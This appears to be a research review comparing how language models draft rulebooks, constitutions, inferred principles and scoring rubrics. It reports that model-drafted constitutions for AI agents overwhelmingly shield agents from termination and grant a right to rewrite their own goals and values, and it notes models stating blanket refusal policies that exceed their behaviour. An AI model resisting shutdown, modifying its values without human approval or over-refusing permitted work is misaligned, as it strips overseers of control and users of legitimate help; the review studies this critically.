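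In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to state their own policies on 45 categories of possible harm. The stated policy was to refuse every request in 20% of categories for GPT-4.1, 44% for OpenAI's o4-mini, 76% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 80% for Llama-3.3-70B. All four models stated the same type of rule in only five categories. These differences suggest that the models might also write different numbers of prohibitions into a rulebook. But the models were describing their own policies, not interpreting a shared principle, and Mittal's demand for precise, testable criteria may have encouraged absolute answers.

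The models' stated policies were also often stricter than their behavior. DeepSeek's stated policy was to refuse all requests for religious proselytizing, but it wrote a post promoting Hinduism when asked. If models draft rules for other models in the same way, a model that follows those rules faithfully would refuse more than the model that wrote them.

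## Forty constitutions drafted by six model families

Mittal's four models described policies of their own, but comparing models as drafters requires giving several of them the same rules to write. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had six models draft constitutions for an imaginary nation of AI agents. These are constitutions in the political sense, the founding law of a society, but each is also a set of rules that a model wrote from a short brief. Ricaud and Galushko mainly wanted to know how creative the models were as lawmakers, but their results also allow one of the most direct comparisons so far of what different models write from the same instructions.

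### The brief and the debate

In each session, one model played every character: a neutral Secretary, who kept the records and wrote the final text, and five debaters (a Global Digital Rights Expert, a Libertarian, a Communitarian, a Pragmatist and an Idealist). In half of the sessions, it also played a Hegemon, an authoritarian whose job was to oppose the others.

Under the brief, the assembly had to write a bill of rights for AI agents living in a virtual world, along with the agents' obligations to each other and the red lines they must not cross. The document had to include negative rights (freedom from interference), positive rights (claims to resources or help) and protections for vulnerable groups. Humans could enter this world in half of the sessions, and the two versions of the task differed only in the word "can" or "cannot".

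Each session had five phases:

1. Each debater drafted three or four articles without seeing anyone else's. The Secretary merged them and removed the names.
2. The debaters reacted to the merged articles, and the Secretary mapped where they agreed and disagreed.
3. Each debater read a summary and made a final argument.
4. The Secretary wrote the constitution from the map and the final arguments, in two to four articles of three to five points each.
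5. The debaters voted for or against every point.

The four conditions varied whether there was a Hegemon and whether there were human visitors. Four of the models went through each condition twice, for eight sessions each. Elephant Alpha and Z-AI's model went through each condition once, for four sessions each. The 40 constitutions contained 627 clauses, or about 16 each. Two Claude models, which were not among the six drafters, proposed a scheme for sorting the clauses, and the researchers refined it into 11 themes and 50 subcategories.

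### What the constitutions had in common

About six of the 11 themes appeared in all or most of the sessions. They included protection from harm, self-determination, due process and safeguards for vulnerable agents. Protection against being shut down was especially common, with 86 clauses on termination in 38 of the 40 sessions. Rules about consent, such as consent to having one's values rewritten, appeared in 35.

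Much of this apparent shared skew follows from the brief, as Ricaud and Galushko acknowledge. A model told to protect vulnerable groups will write a clause about them. The brief didn't mention termination, but a person writing a bill of rights for beings that can be switched off would probably start with it too. Nobody asked people to draft constitutions from the same brief, so there is no way to tell how much of the common core comes from the models.

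The clauses' omissions may be more revealing. Only 18 of the 86 termination clauses specified who may end an agent. Another 27 required due process or a judicial process without specifying who would carry it out, and about two fifths contained no test beyond the word "arbitrary". Human constitutions usually supply these details. The American Bill of Rights also requires due process in a single phrase, but it belongs to a constitution that sets up courts. The limit of four short articles must explain some of this vagueness, but a drafter with room for 16 clauses could have used one to set up a tribunal. A rule against "arbitrary" termination leaves the applying model with nearly as much to decide as the principle did.

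One of the six models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, wrote similarly soft rules in a different experiment. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) had groups of six agents play games of cooperation and trade, proposing and voting on their own rules every ten turns. In one game, players could pay to punish those who contributed too little to a shared pool. An automated search that kept whichever rules produced the best results found a rule requiring this punishment. The deliberating agents never proposed such a rule in 30 runs and preferred norms such as promoting fairness, though one of their rules did set a 5% penalty for low contributions. Niranjani and colleagues think that self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members. That may be right, but the experiment used only one model, so the reluctance could equally be a tendency of GPT-OSS.

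### Where the models differed

The models divided their clauses among the themes quite differently. The table lists the model that represented each family and what stood out in its constitutions.

| Family | Model | Sessions | What stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | About 20% of clauses on red lines and harm |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | About 20% on red lines and harm; 18 of the 33 clauses that mention humans |
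| OpenAI | GPT-OSS-120B | 8 | 12% on cognitive autonomy and expression |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 3.2 | 8 | About 8% on red lines and harm; 9 of the 33 clauses that mention humans |
| Z-AI | GLM-4.5-Air | 4 | 50% on cognitive autonomy and expression; about 8% on red lines and harm |
| Undisclosed | Elephant Alpha | 4 | A right to roll back any change to one's own state |

In a constitution of average length, Z-AI's model wrote about eight clauses on cognitive autonomy and expression, and GPT-OSS wrote two. DeepSeek and Gemini each wrote about three clauses on red lines and harm, while Mistral and Z-AI each wrote one.

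These differences count as model signatures only if they are larger than run-to-run variation, and Ricaud and Galushko publish no test of that. They did run a permutation test on the Hegemon, shuffling the labels on the sessions many times and checking how often the shuffled groups differed as much as the real ones. The constitutions with and without a Hegemon were indistinguishable in their themes. The same test would work for the model families, and anyone could run it because the transcripts and clauses are public.

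Without the test, the format of the constitutions gives some idea of how large a gap chance could produce. The Secretary wrote articles of three to five points, so one extra article on red lines could add more clauses than the average gap between DeepSeek and Mistral. That gap could be real, but it is small enough to need testing. The gap in cognitive autonomy is harder to explain by chance, although Z-AI's average comes from only four constitutions. For its share to average 50%, at least two of the four must have been far above GPT-OSS's average.

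Coding the clauses adds more uncertainty. When two coauthors independently coded 100 clauses, they chose the same theme for 64. They had the most trouble telling apart existential integrity, governance and transparency. Random coding errors would usually make the models look more alike, so they don't explain a gap as wide as Z-AI's. But clauses from a model with a distinctive vocabulary could receive one label more often than their ideas justify. The researchers partly addressed this by using software to group the clauses by similarity without the labels, which produced much the same themes.

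Studies that compared models with themselves make real signatures more plausible. *Who Owns That?* (2026) had 24 model configurations divide ownership among rival claimants in 42 scenarios, five times each. Answers from different configurations were about 1.8 times as far apart as repeated answers from the same one, and the difference was in this direction for 23 of the 24 configurations. But dividing up property is a much narrower task than writing a constitution, and longer texts leave more room for both a model's habits and chance.

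Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) provide another comparison of models writing rules in *Emergence World*. They put ten agents in each of five simulated towns with the same starting constitution and let them amend it over 15 days. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 town added 32 articles, a mixed-model town added 15, and the Gemini 3 Flash town added 12. The Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini towns added none. But all the Grok agents died within four days, and the GPT-5-mini agents died out without ever voting, so those zeros are weak evidence of what rules the models would have written. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and found the same broad pattern, but they publish figures from one run per town and don't rank the models on them.

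Only 33 of the 627 clauses mention humans, and Gemini and Mistral wrote 27 of them, which suggests that the models differ in which topics they cover. Nine of the 20 constitutions written for a brief that included human visitors had a provision about humans, compared with four of the 20 written for a brief that shut humans out. Chance would produce a difference that large about one time in six. The one-word change in the task was evidently not enough to get most of the models to write about humans, and the list of required topics didn't mention them. A developer who wants a rule about human oversight would do better to ask for it explicitly.

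Each family is also represented by only one model, and none of the six was among the strongest available in April 2026. A larger Gemini or Mistral model might have written a different constitution. In earlier comparisons with survey answers, two Claude models fell into quite different groups, so a result for one model may not hold for others in its family.

### Emphasis and contradiction

The share of clauses on each theme measures only a constitution's emphasis. It doesn't show whether two constitutions contradict each other, meaning that one permits or requires what the other forbids. An agent could obey both a Z-AI constitution that is half about freedom of thought and a GPT-OSS constitution that barely mentions it, as long as neither forbids what the other requires.

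Some clauses that look opposed are compatible. Elephant Alpha's constitution gave agents the power to "pause, audit, and roll back any state transition". Another prohibited resetting an agent to an earlier state without its consent, except as an audited last resort. Both let the agent decide whether to return to an earlier version of itself.

Other clauses do conflict. A GPT-OSS draft gave agents a right to modify their "learning objectives, and value-alignment parameters", while a clause in another constitution prohibited self-modifying code that removes built-in ethical constraints. An agent that edited its values to remove such a constraint would violate the second constitution by exercising a right granted in the first. Two drafts by the same model can also conflict in this way.

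One clause allowed an agent to spend at most 2% of its daily computing power on copying itself, and required 70% of a group of resource stewards to approve anything beyond routine maintenance. A constitution with no rule on copying doesn't contradict this, but an agent governed by it might copy itself freely. Whether it does depends on the model applying the constitution, so a difference in emphasis can have the same effect as a contradiction when one constitution omits a theme entirely.

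Ricaud and Galushko don't count the contradictions, so their frequency is unknown. Research on a different task suggests that they may be much rarer than differences of degree. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), several models scored the actions of American presidents on a scale from negative to positive. Different models' scores were mostly 0.67 to 0.88 points apart, compared with 0.27 to 0.55 for two runs of the same model on the same day. But two models gave scores with opposite signs only 4.3% of the time. Gemini's own scores changed sign almost as often, in nearly 4% of repeated runs. A rulebook contains many more decisions than a score does, so even a 4% rate could produce several conflicts in a long rulebook.

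### A right to rewrite oneself

Safety training gives some reason to expect that model-written rules will be restrictive. If models leaned toward caution on every subject, they should have done so on self-modification, since AI systems that can rewrite their own goals are a common worry in AI safety. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), written by human experts at IDAIS, an international series of meetings on AI safety, proposes that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

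Of the 49 clauses about an agent changing itself, 41 made self-modification a right, four restricted it or required some kind of approval, and none banned it outright. The right appeared in three quarters of the sessions and in all six model families. Mistral's version let agents "autonomously evolve their goals, values, and capabilities".

This is good evidence against the idea that models always write cautious rules. The brief called for red lines as well as rights, so the models had an obvious place for a prohibition but rarely included one. It is weaker evidence that they approve of AI systems rewriting themselves, because the brief described the agents as citizens and told the assembly to write their freedoms, while the scientists at IDAIS were writing about risks to humanity. A drafter who is careful about the agents' interests would worry about someone else changing them, and the constitutions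 contain many protections against that.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such framing can matter. Five models chose between pairs of outcomes, either with no other task or while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three settings. In a related test comparing countries, changing the task significantly altered a large Llama model's choices in 37% of comparisons, while rewording the prompt did so in only 10%. Claude wasn't among the six drafters, and choosing between two outcomes is a different task from drafting rules. Still, the six drafters might well restrict self-modification if a company asked them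 to write rules for its software agents.

Ricaud and Galushko suggest that the models treated self-modification as a kind of learning, which is the nearest human equivalent and sounds harmless. Ten clauses mention something an agent learns and its code or architecture in the same sentence, and no constitution distinguishes adapting to experience from rewriting one's objectives. If this explanation is right, the models extended a familiar right to a case where it permits far more, rather than weighing the danger and accepting it. A developer could have the same problem with an ordinary principle such as "let users customize the assistant" if the drafting model treats turning off a safeguard as one more preference.

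These constitutions concern AI agents, which limits what the results can show about such ordinary principles. For example, what Gemini and Mistral wrote about rollback is little help in predicting how they would expand a principle about medical privacy. The brief contained headings but almost no values to interpret, and no public had endorsed anything in it. The models therefore had more freedom than they would when expanding a developer's list of principles or inferring principles from people's recorded choices, so the differences between them may be unusually large. Developers also train models in how to talk about their own nature, which could give them special habits when they write rules about AI agents.

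### The first speaker and the missing opponent

The debate could have shaped the constitutions as much as the model did. To test this, the researchers had two outside models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, write each constitution twice, once from the opening proposals alone and once from the later debate. In the versions written from the debate, the share of clauses on equality rose from 4.2 to 6.9%, and the share on cognitive autonomy fell from 20.5 to 18.4%. These shifts were larger than expected by chance but small next to the 38-point gap between Z-AI and GPT-OSS.

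The Digital Rights Expert had far more influence than the other characters, supplying 36% of the clauses that the researchers could trace to an opening proposal, compared with about 15% for each of the other regular debaters. They attribute this to a programming accident. The software loaded the characters in alphabetical order of file name, so the Expert's proposals came first in every session.

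The order may not be the whole reason, because the Expert was also the only regular debater with documents to consult, including a European declaration on digital rights and a draft United Nations compact. Proposals based on real legal texts might have survived in any position. Research on order doesn't settle the matter. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders for three characters. The first speaker pulled the others toward its side early on, but the effect had faded by the closing remarks. *When Order Matters* (2026) describes an experiment in which viewpoints placed later had more influence. Giving the documents to a different character, or changing the file names, would have separated the effect of the order from the effect of the documents.

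The Expert's share was stable across the model families, so it probably doesn't explain why their constitutions differed. It may have made them more alike, since every assembly gave extra weight to a character with the same four documents. Some of the common core could come from those documents. Mistral, for instance, reproduced the European Union's legal definition of consent as "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" almost word for word. It might have found the definition quoted in one of the two books on digital rights in the Expert's collection, which didn't include the regulation itself, or learned it in training.

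The Hegemon failed in a different way. Z-AI's Hegemon voted against 94% of the points, while Mistral's and Elephant Alpha's voted for every one. Those two made opening proposals that were already indistinguishable from cooperative ones, so they hadn't given in to pressure from the others. The Libertarian also varied, opposing 37% of the points in Gemini's sessions, 3% in Mistral's and none in Elephant Alpha's.

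Ricaud and Galushko note that a single opponent can't defeat a provision under majority rule. The votes couldn't have changed the clauses they analyzed, because the Secretary had finished the text before anyone voted. An opponent could only have influenced the text through proposals and arguments, and even the Hegemons that did oppose the others had no measurable effect on the text's themes. Assigning one model six characters is therefore a poor substitute for using six drafters. The researchers suggest combining different models, so that one can cover what another overlooks.

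## Principles inferred from the same human choices by different models

The brief for the AI agents' constitutions contained almost no values, so it did little to restrain the six models' habits. Records of human choices constrain a drafting model more. In Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), a model is given pairs of responses, with the one a person preferred marked in each, and writes principles that would explain the preferences. Researchers can then test whether the principles predict choices the model wasn't given. Working from the same evidence, with the same test available, could lead different models to write very similar principles.

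### From choices to a list of principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, treat the task as a kind of compression. They look for the short list of principles *c* that maximizes

agreement(*p*ₒ, *p*ₘ(*c*)), where |*c*| ≤ *n*

Here *p*ₒ stands for people's original choices and *p*ₘ(*c*) for the choices that a language model makes when it follows the list. Agreement is the percentage of choices that match, and *n* is the maximum number of principles, usually five. The procedure has five steps:

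1. A model reads one pair at a time and proposes several short rules, each beginning "Select the response that".
2. Software groups rules with similar meanings.
3. The software keeps one rule from each group, picked at random.
4. A model applies each remaining rule to every pair and records which response the rule favors, if either.
5. The software discards rules that seldom apply or predict badly, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

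To test this on a case with a known answer, the researchers made 30 pairs of texts from three arbitrary preferences, including cats over dogs and lemon over raspberry ice cream. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched 38% of the choices without a list of rules and 87% with the lists it had written. The lists included the right rule about cats, but one also favored "a humorous pet-owner interaction", and another favored "a tangy treat for refreshment". The researchers had not put a preference for humor into the data, but the preferred stories happened to fit that rule well enough for it to pass testing.

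Two responses differ in dozens of ways, and a person's choice between them doesn't show which difference mattered. The drafting model has to decide which differences to mention, and its trained defaults can influence that decision. Findeis and colleagues note that when one list of principles predicts people's choices well, other lists usually would too, and they warn against treating such a list as people's actual reasons.

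The prompt also influences the rules. One of the two prompts for the first step described the annotators as looking for bad responses and requested only rules that select a bad trait. GPT-4o drafted lists this way from AlpacaEval, a set of human choices between answers to instructions. Two of the three published lists begin with a rule to select the response that "includes redundant information". When GPT-4o-mini tested a nearly identical rule on all 648 choices in the set, the rule applied to 7% of the pairs and matched the human choice in only 44.7% of those. The rule may still reflect a real preference, since annotators often favor long answers, but GPT-4o had worked from just 65 choices, so it may also have picked up a chance pattern.

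### Discoverer, annotator and executor

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) separates three roles in this process: discoverer, annotator and executor. The discoverer writes the principles, so it is the drafting model. For each principle and each pair of responses, the annotator votes for one response or marks the principle as not applicable. The executor turns the list of principles, or the votes, into a final choice. The annotator and executor together act as the applying model.

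In one pair of stories about pets, the first is about a cat that hides on top of the refrigerator and knocks down a stack of plates, and the second is about a dog that drags his owner after a squirrel. The label marks the cat story as the better one. Suppose the discoverer explains this with two rules, "choose the story with a cat" and "choose the story with a funny scene between pet and owner".

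Now suppose a new pair consists of a dull story about a cat and a very funny one about a dog. The annotator votes for the cat story under the first rule and for the dog story under the second. The third rule, about ice cream, doesn't apply, so the executor has to break a tie. Clifford and colleagues' majority vote would pick whichever story came first, while their "priority vote" would follow the rule that had been more accurate in training. A language model acting as executor would read the list and use its own weighting of cats and jokes. The written list gives no order of importance, so all three methods are compatible with it.

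### Two lists from the same dataset

Clifford and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on three datasets. One was PRISM, a collection of preferences from 1,396 people who had talked with 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects. The researchers used 800 PRISM comparisons for writing and selecting principles and another 400 for testing. The table shows some of the principles from DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini. Each principle begins "Select the response that".

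| DeepSeek v3.1 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|
| "expresses understanding of the user's concern" | "invites further elaboration on topics" |
| "focuses on interpersonal relationships context" | "acknowledges individual couple's needs" |
| "fully embodies the character's traits" | "includes practical cashflow management advice" |
| "provides more detailed meal descriptions" | "avoids mentioning previous recipe failures" |

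With DeepSeek's list, DeepSeek predicted 65.7% of the held-out choices. With GPT-4o-mini's list, GPT-4o-mini predicted 66.0%, a difference of about one comparison in 400.

The researchers describe DeepSeek's principles as more about relationships and storytelling, and GPT-4o-mini's as more about managing the conversation and giving practical advice. That is a fair description of the ten principles they print from each list of 30, but they didn't measure how much the lists overlap. Some principles on the two lists cover the same subjects, such as food and couples.

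Equal scores are poor evidence that the lists mean the same thing, because two lists can each score 66% by getting different choices right. With these scores, the two sets of predictions could match on as few as 32% of the comparisons or on nearly all of them. If the errors were unrelated, the predictions would match on about 55%. The match rate would have measured similarity better than the two scores, but Clifford and colleagues don't report it for this pair.

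Even lists that predicted exactly the same choices could differ in meaning, because good qualities tend to occur together. A response that shows understanding of someone's worry may also invite them to say more, so a rule about either quality would select it. The two rules would lead to different choices only when a response has one quality without the other. A model trained on one of the rules might produce many such responses.

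The executor can also hide a difference between lists, because a language model can fall back on its own idea of a good answer when the list is vague or irrelevant. On AlpacaEval, Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched 73% of human choices with no list and 68% with lists it had written. Clifford and colleagues also tried a majority vote on the two PRISM lists, and DeepSeek's list scored 65.2% while GPT-4o-mini's scored 60.8%. With 400 comparisons, that gap could be chance, or it may mean that GPT-4o-mini's own judgment made up for a weaker list.

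### How much of the difference comes from the drafter?

Clifford and colleagues picked this pair of runs because the scores were so close. The pair is therefore good evidence that two quite different lists can fit the same data about equally well, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Close scores weren't rare, though, since all six models scored between 65.7% and 70.3% on PRISM.

It is harder to tell whether the difference in content comes from the model that wrote the principles. The researchers changed the whole setup, so GPT-4o-mini also voted on its own candidates, and those votes determined which 30 survived. The two models may also have read different conversations. A run used about 100 calls to write its 400 candidates, with one comparison per call, so each model probably saw only about an eighth of the 800 training comparisons. If the two runs drew different samples, GPT-4o-mini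 may have written a rule about cleaning only because it had read a conversation about cleaning. At least half of the principles on each list were similarly narrow, applying to fewer than 8% of comparisons.

The same model's lists can also vary a lot from run to run. Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o write several lists from the choices of one group of PRISM participants. One list favored a response that "avoids pretending to have human emotions", another favored one that "emphasizes freshness and deliciousness", and a third favored one that "mentions mindfulness and emotional awareness". For a second group, whose choices leaned toward short answers, all three printed lists favored concision. This suggests that a model can repeatedly find a clear pattern in people's choices, but that its lists can differ about as visibly as DeepSeek's and GPT-4o-mini's did when there is no such pattern.

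As with the constitutions, telling a model's signature from chance would take repeated drafts, but the test here would need fairly few resources. Several discoverers and some people would each write many lists from the same pairs, and one annotator and one executor would handle all the lists.

### When models read the same principle

In a second experiment, Clifford and colleagues tested whether different models apply the same principle in the same way. They sampled ten ordinary principles from each of the six discoverers and had all six models apply all 60. When two models both judged a principle applicable, they voted for the same response 72.2% of the time, compared with 73.0% for principles from an improved method. A model that repeated the task voted for the same response 80.5% of the time, and agreement by chance would be 50%.

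This result shows that two models can interpret the same sentence differently when they apply it, which would be true even if every drafter wrote identical lists. A developer who sees new behavior after replacing a model can therefore test whether drafting is responsible by having the new model apply the old rulebook. If the behavior still changes, the drafting isn't the cause.

GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six models, accounts for a good part of the disagreement. It agreed with each of the others only 65 to 67% of the time on the ordinary principles, and without it the average rises to about 75%. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o agreed 79.9% of the time, nearly as often as a typical model agreed with itself. The estimates for single pairs of models are uncertain by 6 points or more, but capable models may well differ less in how they read principles than the overall average suggests.

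A list can also keep much of its meaning when another developer's model uses it. In a test with reversed labels, where the "right" choice was the response that people had rejected, Findeis and colleagues gave one of GPT-4o's lists to two Claude 3 models. With the list, GPT-4o matched 70% of the reversed choices and the Claude models matched 59 to 60%, up from 24 and 37% without it. The list evidently conveyed the reversed preference to all three models, though best to GPT-4o, which had written it. That gap doesn't prove that models interpret their own wording best, because GPT-4o may simply be better at following rules that conflict with its defaults.

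### Refining the principles with ICAI+

Clifford and colleagues tried to reduce ambiguity with a method they call ICAI+, which changes only the drafting stage. The annotator tested each candidate principle on up to 100 comparisons. In most runs, the software dropped a principle early if it applied to fewer than 2% of them or was right less than 55% of the time. If its accuracy was between 55 and 65%, the discoverer rewrote it using examples that the principle had got right and wrong.

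On AlpacaEval, the ordinary method produced rules such as choosing the response that "uses bullet points for clarity". ICAI+ produced conditional rules, such as favoring "concrete feature specifics, except when the prompt requests brevity". The rewriting prompt had called for exceptions, so only their content might be evidence of a model's habits, since a handful of failed examples usually fits more than one exception.

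To measure the effect, the researchers compared two ways of applying the principles: a language model that read the whole list, and a majority vote. The two made the same choice 73.4% of the time with ordinary principles and 78.4% with ICAI+, averaged over 18 combinations of model and dataset. With ICAI+, the majority vote's accuracy rose from 60.7 to 64.6%, and the language model's from 64.5 to only 65.5%. The agreement figures are uncertain by about 4 points either way, so the size of the gain is rough. Still, a developer could use the refined principles with a majority vote, which anyone can recount, and lose little accuracy.

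The refinement helped agreement between models much less. The models voted the same way only slightly more often, and their agreement on whether a principle applied fell from 82.8% to 80.9%. Exceptions give a reader more to interpret, and most of the drop came from GPT-5.4-nano, which may have struggled with the longer rules.

*Democratic ICAI* (2026) instead collects competing explanations for each choice from a debate among personas. This could bring in considerations that a single reading misses, although personas played by one model may share its defaults. Principles built from people's stated reasons would require less guesswork.

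### Model-written conflicts as a test of OpenAI's rules

Disagreement between models can also help developers find gaps in a rulebook. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, used this disagreement to examine the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that other researchers had extracted from real conversations with Claude. For each pair, they had models write a user request that brought the two values into conflict, along with versions that leaned heavily toward one value. This produced more than 300,000 reasonably distinct requests.

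One request was about whether an internet company should charge poorer rural customers less. Claude Opus 4 argued for fairness, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. For every request, Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale for each value, from 0 for strong opposition to 6 for strong support, and the researchers had a model place the answers of twelve models on the scales. They defined disagreement on a request *x* as

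*D*(*x*) = max(SD₁, SD₂)

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores on the two values. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

Five of the twelve were OpenAI models. One of them, o3, also judged whether the five models' answers complied with the Model Spec, alongside Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Counting answers that the judges found ambiguous, all five models failed together on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of requests where they disagreed strongly, nearly five times as often. The researchers report a range of 5 to 13 times, which also covers the larger gap in joint failures between requests with the most disagreement (9.7%) and those with the least (0.7%). At least one of the five failed on 24% of the random requests and on 82% of those with strong disagreement.

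When five very different answers all fail, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. Zhang and colleagues found requests where helping would break a safety rule and refusing would break the instruction to "assume best intentions". But some requests are hard under any rules, and these could make models both disagree and fail. In a summary of the study, they acknowledge that gaps in the specification may not be the only reason models diverge.

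The judges also had trouble interpreting the text, and any two of them agreed on 68 to 77% of the answers. In one case, a parent wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model provided it. OpenAI's o3 judged this acceptable because the curriculum contained nothing false, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged that leaving out established theories broke the rule on factual accuracy. People might also disagree about this case, since the Model Spec doesn't specify whether an omission can be inaccurate.

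Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 each wrote about a third of the requests. Zhang and colleagues used more than one model because they noticed that the three had different styles and favored different topics. They don't report results by generator, so it is unknown whether the choice of generator affected the failure rates. Using several generators reduces the influence of each model's own tendencies but doesn't remove any biases they share. Claude's influence is unusually strong in this study, since Claude models wrote most of the requests and the scales, and the values came from Claude's conversations.

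Some of the requests are very alike. In one printed example, the writer is a parent considering a job at a startup with 70- to 80-hour weeks. The writer's child wants them as a soccer coach, the other parent is struggling, and the writer's own father was always away. A second request has all these details, yet the two are just different enough to count as distinct by the researchers' measure. Two such requests can't establish a habit, but they show why a large set of test cases may be less varied than its size suggests.

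Safety training also shaped the collection, because the generators refused many requests to write about sensitive subjects and the researchers removed the refusals. They say that real biological and chemical dangers are underrepresented as a result. The researchers therefore tested the specification less on some of the cases where a gap could do the most harm.

More recent tests go through such documents rule by rule. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026) divides Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's own tests. Dividing a long document into separate statements is itself drafting, because someone has to decide which qualifications to keep and what counts as a pass.

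## Scoring rubrics written by different models

When researchers compared the principles that different models inferred from the PRISM conversations, each model applied its own list, so the results combined the effects of writing the principles and reading them. Rubrics make these effects easier to separate because a researcher can have one model score the same responses under rubrics by different authors. Any difference in the scores then comes from the author or from chance in the writing or judging. The researcher can also compare the scores with human preferences, software tests or an expert's rubric. Rubrics therefore provide the cleanest measurements of a drafting model's influence, although most concern images, code and medical answers.

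### One judge, three authors

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) presents a method for writing rubrics for judging AI-generated images. As in Inverse Constitutional AI, a model writes rules that would explain people's choices. It writes five candidate rubrics for each pair of images. If a candidate doesn't lead to the right choice for that pair, the model rewrites it up to five times before discarding it. A model then merges the remaining candidates into one rubric for the whole task.

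In one test, the researchers kept Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and changed only the model that wrote the rubric.

| Author of the rubric | Judge's agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, a small Alibaba model | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | 78.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.2% |

All three rubrics helped, and only 1.7 points separated the best from the worst. The researchers conclude that a rubric's structure matters more than any outlook its author shares with the judge. They write that Qwen's rubric, the weakest, closed more than half of the gap between no rubric and Gemini's own. By their figures it closed slightly less than half (1.6 of 3.3 points), but this barely affects their conclusion.

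The test probably cannot rank the three authors. In a separate experiment on the same collection of images, Gemini agreed with people 76.6% of the time without a rubric and 78.3% with its own. The setups were nominally the same, yet these figures differ from those in the table by 0.7 and 0.9 points, about as large as the gaps of 0.8 and 0.9 points between neighboring authors.

Other parts of the setup affected accuracy far more than which model wrote the rubric. When the brief included examples of human preferences with reasons, Gemini's accuracy with its own rubric rose from 78.3 to 90.8%. Without those examples, swapping the order of the two images lowered its accuracy from 92.2 to 64.4%. When Qwen was both author and judge, writing 20 candidates per pair instead of one added 4.6 points.

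As with the lists inferred from PRISM, similar accuracy doesn't mean the rubrics were similar. The method also gave the drafting models less freedom than a broad principle would, since it kept only candidate rubrics that fit a recorded human choice.

Gemini did best with its own rubric, perhaps because it wrote the best one or because it interpreted its own wording best. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found a separate bias, in which judges favor their own *outputs*, even on criteria that software can check. That bias skewed scores by up to 10 points on HealthBench, a test of medical advice with expert-written rubrics.

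Models' rubrics differ more when the models work from a question alone. In *GenRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven general-purpose models write rubrics for the same 700 questions on health, finance, law and research. One judge scored the same eight responses to each question under every rubric, and the researchers compared the rankings with those from expert-written rubrics. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order, average agreement ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.43 for GPT-5.2. With 700 questions per model, chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

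The gap may come more from how much each model writes than from what it prioritizes. GPT-5.2's rubrics averaged 647 tokens (short pieces of text), while those from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B averaged 214. The three models that wrote the longest rubrics also agreed best with the experts. A longer rubric can cover more and leaves fewer responses tied. Length is also a trained default, but a developer can control it with one line in the brief.

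### Three rubrics from one author

In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) measured how much rubrics for software repairs varied from run to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a description of a problem, explored the project's code, and wrote roughly ten yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5.4 then checked proposed repairs against the criteria. Each repair's score, from 0 to 1, was the weighted share of criteria it satisfied.

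For each of 100 tasks, Claude wrote three rubrics from the same brief, and GPT-5.4 scored four repairs five times under each rubric. The standard deviation between rubrics was 0.0814, about four times the average of 0.0200 for repeated scores under one rubric. GPT-5.4 applied each rubric fairly consistently, so most of the variation came from differences among the rubrics Claude wrote.

In a larger sample of 1,451 repairs, the scores from two of Claude's rubrics for the same repair differed by about 0.11 on average. Any two of the rubrics ranked the four repairs identically for only 33 to 37 of the 100 tasks.

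In all three sets of rubrics, Claude wrote an average of 10.4 or 10.5 criteria per rubric and divided the weight among four categories in nearly the same proportions, but the specific criteria within those categories differed. Two rulebooks with the same share of clauses on each theme, as in the comparison of constitutions for AI agents, could likewise lead to different decisions.

Suppose that Claude and Gemini each write one rubric for a task, and a repair scores 0.11 higher under Claude's. It would be tempting to conclude that Gemini is the stricter author, but two rubrics by Claude alone typically differ by that much. More tasks would help, because chance differences partly cancel. If they are independent from task to task, the standard deviation of the difference in average score over 100 tasks is about

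√2 × 0.0814 / √100 ≈ 0.012

A consistent difference of 0.05 between two rubric authors would be clear over 100 tasks but undetectable in one. Gerek and colleagues found the same stability in their averages. A repair that passed the project's tests had a 0.84, 0.84 and 0.82 chance of outscoring one that failed with the three sets of rubrics, respectively.

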